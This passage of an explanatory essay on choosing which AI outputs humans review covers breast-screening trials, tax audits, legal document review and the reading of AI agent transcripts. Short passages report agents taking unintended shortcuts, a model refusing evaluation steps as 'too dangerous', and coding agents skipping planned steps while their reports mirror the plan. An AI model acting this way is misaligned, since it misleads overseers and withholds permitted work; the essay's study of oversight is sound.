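The audit also gives a misleading error rate of 12.3%, when the true rate is 3.9%. An auditor who knows how often the reviewer catches errors (70%) and rejects correct predictions (10%) can recover the true rate with the formula for AI judges:

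(0.123 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) ≈ 0.039

This correction depends heavily on the value assumed for a. Someone who thought a was 8% would estimate an error rate of 7%. Having a second expert check the roughly 25 items marked wrong would remove most false alarms without having to assume a value for a, but it would not find the errors the first reviewer missed.

Second readings can also help a team catch errors, but single readings catch more in total when all items are equally likely to be wrong. Suppose reviewing each of 10 items once catches 70% of their errors. Reviewing only five of them, twice each, would take the same time and catch 91% of the errors in those five.

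That changes when the unsure items run out. Ignoring false alarms, a reviewer who read all 1,000 once would catch 210 of the 300 errors and leave 90 among the 790 items approved. A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors would find about 16 more by rereading 200 approved items, but only about 1.4 by reading 200 confident items for the first time. The second reviewer may well miss many of the same errors as the first, but rereading would still find more errors even if the second reviewer caught only 7% of those left in the approved items.

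## Evidence from review systems in use

European guidelines for breast screening recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but many countries have too few radiologists to keep this up. A large Swedish trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify which mammograms need two readers.

Such trials are rare. Most organisations apply one selection rule to everything and have no comparison group, so they can't tell how another rule would have done. They also can't count errors in the items they don't review, unless they check a random sample of those items or learn of the errors in some other way.

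### Which mammograms get two readers

The trial is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). It ran within Sweden's national screening programme and randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

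1. An AI system gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all scans at each score.
2. One radiologist reads scans that score 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist sees the score but first reads the scan without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then looks again with marks on the areas the AI found suspicious.
4. The radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The instructions were to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

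The radiologists therefore saw a prediction for every scan and a simple explanation, the marks, for about 30% of them.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. The latest follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The interval-cancer counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

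| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The trial measured the number of readings, not the time they took, so the time saved could be smaller if the scans that still got two readers took longer to read.

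The main purpose of the trial was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which it did narrowly. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

The sensitivity figures need some care because sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and the known cancers are only those found by screening or diagnosed during follow-up. Random assignment should have put nearly equal numbers of women with cancer in the two groups, but the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group 355. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Some of the 65 extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the usual readers would have found at the next screening round. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning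 they would never have caused harm. Either kind raises the AI group's sensitivity without preventing an interval cancer.

Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is some evidence of benefit, but a harmless cancer would also tend to be small. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would be stronger evidence of earlier detection. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

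The trial also can't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effects of the scores, the marks and the recall instruction, because the AI group got all of them. The selection rule explains the reduction in readings but is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, since dropping second readings doesn't by itself detect cancers.

Dropping the second reading for most women did little harm, probably because it would have found few extra cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, which would be about 23 in the AI group. They also cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. As a rough estimate, if the second reader's extra cancers followed the same pattern, using one reader for women with lower scores would miss about three of those cancers and save some 48,000 readings.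 The true loss is probably larger, because a cancer that one radiologist overlooks may also be hard for the AI to detect. In those earlier studies, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10.

Using a risk score in breast screening is safer than many other uses for two reasons. In the trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, even those with low scores. Missed cancers also tend to cause symptoms eventually, so the trial could count them. By contrast, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan may never learn that the applicant would have repaid it.

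The results come from one AI system and one reading centre, where most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. Studies elsewhere also found more cancers, with increases of 17–18%, but they did not assign women at random.

In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began to use AI routinely. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the evidence is weaker without a comparison group. The study compared only two periods, so a change in patients or staff could also have caused the drop.

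### Tax audits and the research sample

The US Internal Revenue Service aims most audits at returns that seem likely to understate tax, so these audits give a distorted picture of taxpayers as a whole. Its National Research Program separately audits a random sample, drawn at different rates from different groups. The agency uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to improve the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits.

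A made-up example shows the drawbacks and benefits of the random sample. Suppose a tax agency receives a million returns and can audit 1,000. A model flags 10,000 returns, which understate the tax owed by $10,000 each on average, while the other 990,000 understate it by $500 each.

| Audits of flagged returns | Random audits of the rest | Underpaid tax found | Share of the tax gap the audits can estimate |
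|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | $10 million | 17% |
| 800 | 200 | $8.1 million | 100% |

Of the $595 million total gap, $495 million is in returns the model didn't flag. Moving 200 audits to those returns loses $1.9 million in revenue but lets the agency roughly estimate the gap in that group. If underpayments on these returns have a standard deviation of $2,000, the standard error of the estimate is about $140 million.

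Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, proposed a single rule for selecting tax returns to audit, both to recover tax and to estimate the tax gap. A model predicts how much each return underpays, and the program groups returns with similar predictions. It samples more heavily from the groups with high predictions but gives every return a known chance of selection above zero, so each audit can also count, with the right weight, towards the estimate. The rule uses only the predicted amounts, so nobody reviews the model's reasons for them.

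The researchers tested the rule on returns from past random audits, because the correct result was already on file for any return the rule selected. The rule found about as much underpaid tax as the rules they compared it with, and its estimate of the gap was unbiased. Because this was a simulation on past data, it couldn't show whether taxpayers would change what they report after learning how the new rule worked.

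Random selection doesn't help with errors that auditors can't recognise. Guyton and colleagues (2021) found in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* that random audits miss much of the evasion by wealthy people through offshore accounts and certain kinds of business. An estimate based only on what auditors find is therefore too low, and the tax agency adjusts its figures for undetected income.

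### What lawyers leave unread

In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files for documents relevant to the case. Lawyers often use technology-assisted review, in which a program ranks the documents by predicted relevance, lawyers read the highest-ranked ones, and the program retrains on their decisions and ranks the rest again. The lawyers judge whether each document is relevant, but they don't normally correct the program's reasons for a ranking.

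Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared having lawyers read the highest-ranked documents with having them first train the program on its most uncertain documents or on random ones. Reading the highest-ranked documents generally found as many relevant ones with less work. The study simulated the reviewers from stored judgements, but the result makes sense for this task because every relevant document a lawyer reads counts towards the goal at once, whereas time spent on uncertain documents helps only if the later ranking improves enough.

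When relevant documents become scarce, the lawyers stop and check a random sample of what they haven't read. Suppose they have read 100,000 of a million documents and found 40,000 relevant ones. They then draw 1,500 of the 900,000 unread documents and find that 6 are relevant, or 0.4%. That implies about 3,600 of the unread documents are relevant, so the review found about 92% of the total. Because the sample contained only 6 relevant documents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 84% to 97%.

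When relevant documents are rare, a review can miss a large share of them even if only a tiny percentage of the unread pile is relevant. Suppose the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents and 0.1% of the unread ones were relevant. That rate is lower than 0.4%, but they would have missed 900 relevant documents and found only 53% of the total. Similarly, if an AI system makes few errors, a 0.1% error rate among the predictions nobody reviewed could still account for half of all its errors.

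### Choosing which AI transcripts to read

People who test AI agents before release have a similar reading problem. Each run leaves a transcript with the agent's trace, its messages and often its written reasoning, so a reader can check both what the agent did and the explanation it gave.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, collected current practice from AISI and six other organisations. They advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more of them. The selection can be random or targeted, and among the targets they suggest are:

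- successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut
- runs that came close to a limit on messages or steps, which can point to faulty tools or a badly designed task
- runs that barely passed or barely failed
- tasks on which repeated attempts got very different scores
- cases where the model solved harder tasks but failed easier ones.

The first of these looks for right answers with unsound reasons.

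They also recommend reading extra transcripts from small but important groups. If 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis, a random sample of 40 will include two on average and has a 13% chance of including none. A reviewer who reads 20 crisis conversations and 20 others will learn more about how the model handles a crisis, but has to weight the two groups to estimate how common any behaviour is overall.

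In the guide's worked example, a model did worse than expected on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined certain steps, often calling them "too dangerous", so the low scores partly reflected refusals rather than a lack of skill. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. Dubois and colleagues warn that reading transcripts this way can suggest explanations, but establishing how often they apply takes a systematic analysis afterwards. The guide gathers advice and doesn't test which way of choosing transcripts finds the most problems.

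Some transcripts are now too long for anyone to read. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper about it. The agent handed work to other agents 79 times, and together they produced 13 million tokens (words or parts of words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 650 hours to read them.

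Transect, AISI's software for this problem, selects passages within a transcript. Language models divide the run into phases and label what the agent was doing in each. A reviewer sees the labels on a timeline beside the number of tokens used and can click through to the original text. In the example, the timeline showed a lot of routine operational work and writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper might not have noticed.

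The labels can be wrong, so Transect can have another model check those with low confidence or low agreement, plus a few chosen at random. The random checks can catch labels that are wrong despite high confidence. The random fifth of solutions in the OPV project did the same, but human experts checked those.

One of the built-in labels could also misdirect reviewers. Transect classifies each helper agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. A helper that was told to tidy files and did something else would carry a harmless-sounding label. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated the software on a single run and didn't test whether it helps reviewers find more problems.

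### Spot checks by software developers

Developers who use coding agents at work have to decide every day how much of the output to read. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 of them in mid-2025 about how they decide. All 17 used agents regularly, and twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

The developers matched their effort to what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Others let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and after it finished, many relied on four shortcuts:

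- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

These shortcuts mix checks of the output with checks of explanations. Each saves time but misses certain errors. Skimming finds what looks wrong at a glance. Tests find only the faults someone thought to test for, and several developers said this shortcut was only as good as the tests. The last shortcut removes human review where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same error.

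Session records give some idea of how safe it is to check only a coding agent's plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans with their actions in 2,646 sessions and found that agents left out 28% of the planned steps on average. The true figure may be lower, because a language model extracted many of the plans and about a fifth of the steps in a checked sample weren't in the session text. The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of the work. A developer who compares the report with the plan could therefore find that they match in the very sessions where the agent did something else.

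However, developers were no more likely to change or delete the agent's code afterwards in sessions where it had strayed further from the plan. Sending those sessions to a reviewer would therefore have been no better than picking sessions at random for finding code that developers later changed. But later changes are an imperfect measure of error, since developers correct only the faults they notice. Neither the interviews nor the session records include a random sample of accepted code that an expert then checked in full, so they can't show how many errors the spot checks missed.

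### Tools that leave the choice to the user

Researchers have studied active learning for more than thirty years, but many tools for labelling data don't use it. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp et al., 2026) surveyed 184 papers on interactive visual tools for machine learning. Thirty-six described tools that let people add or correct labels, and only about eight described active learning. In most of the labelling tools, users browse the data and decide for themselves what to label.

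Twenty-two of the 36 tools showed neither the correct label nor the model's prediction for individual items, although tools commonly showed how right and wrong predictions were distributed. Xing and colleagues recommend that labelling tools suggest the next item by default and show the model's prediction with its confidence. They leave open how to keep the displayed prediction from influencing the person's answer.

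All the papers came from one visualisation conference, so the survey describes research tools better than commercial ones. It also doesn't compare models trained with and without active learning. Relying on browsing may be a missed opportunity, or browsing may work well enough when a good display lets people see a cluster of errors for themselves.
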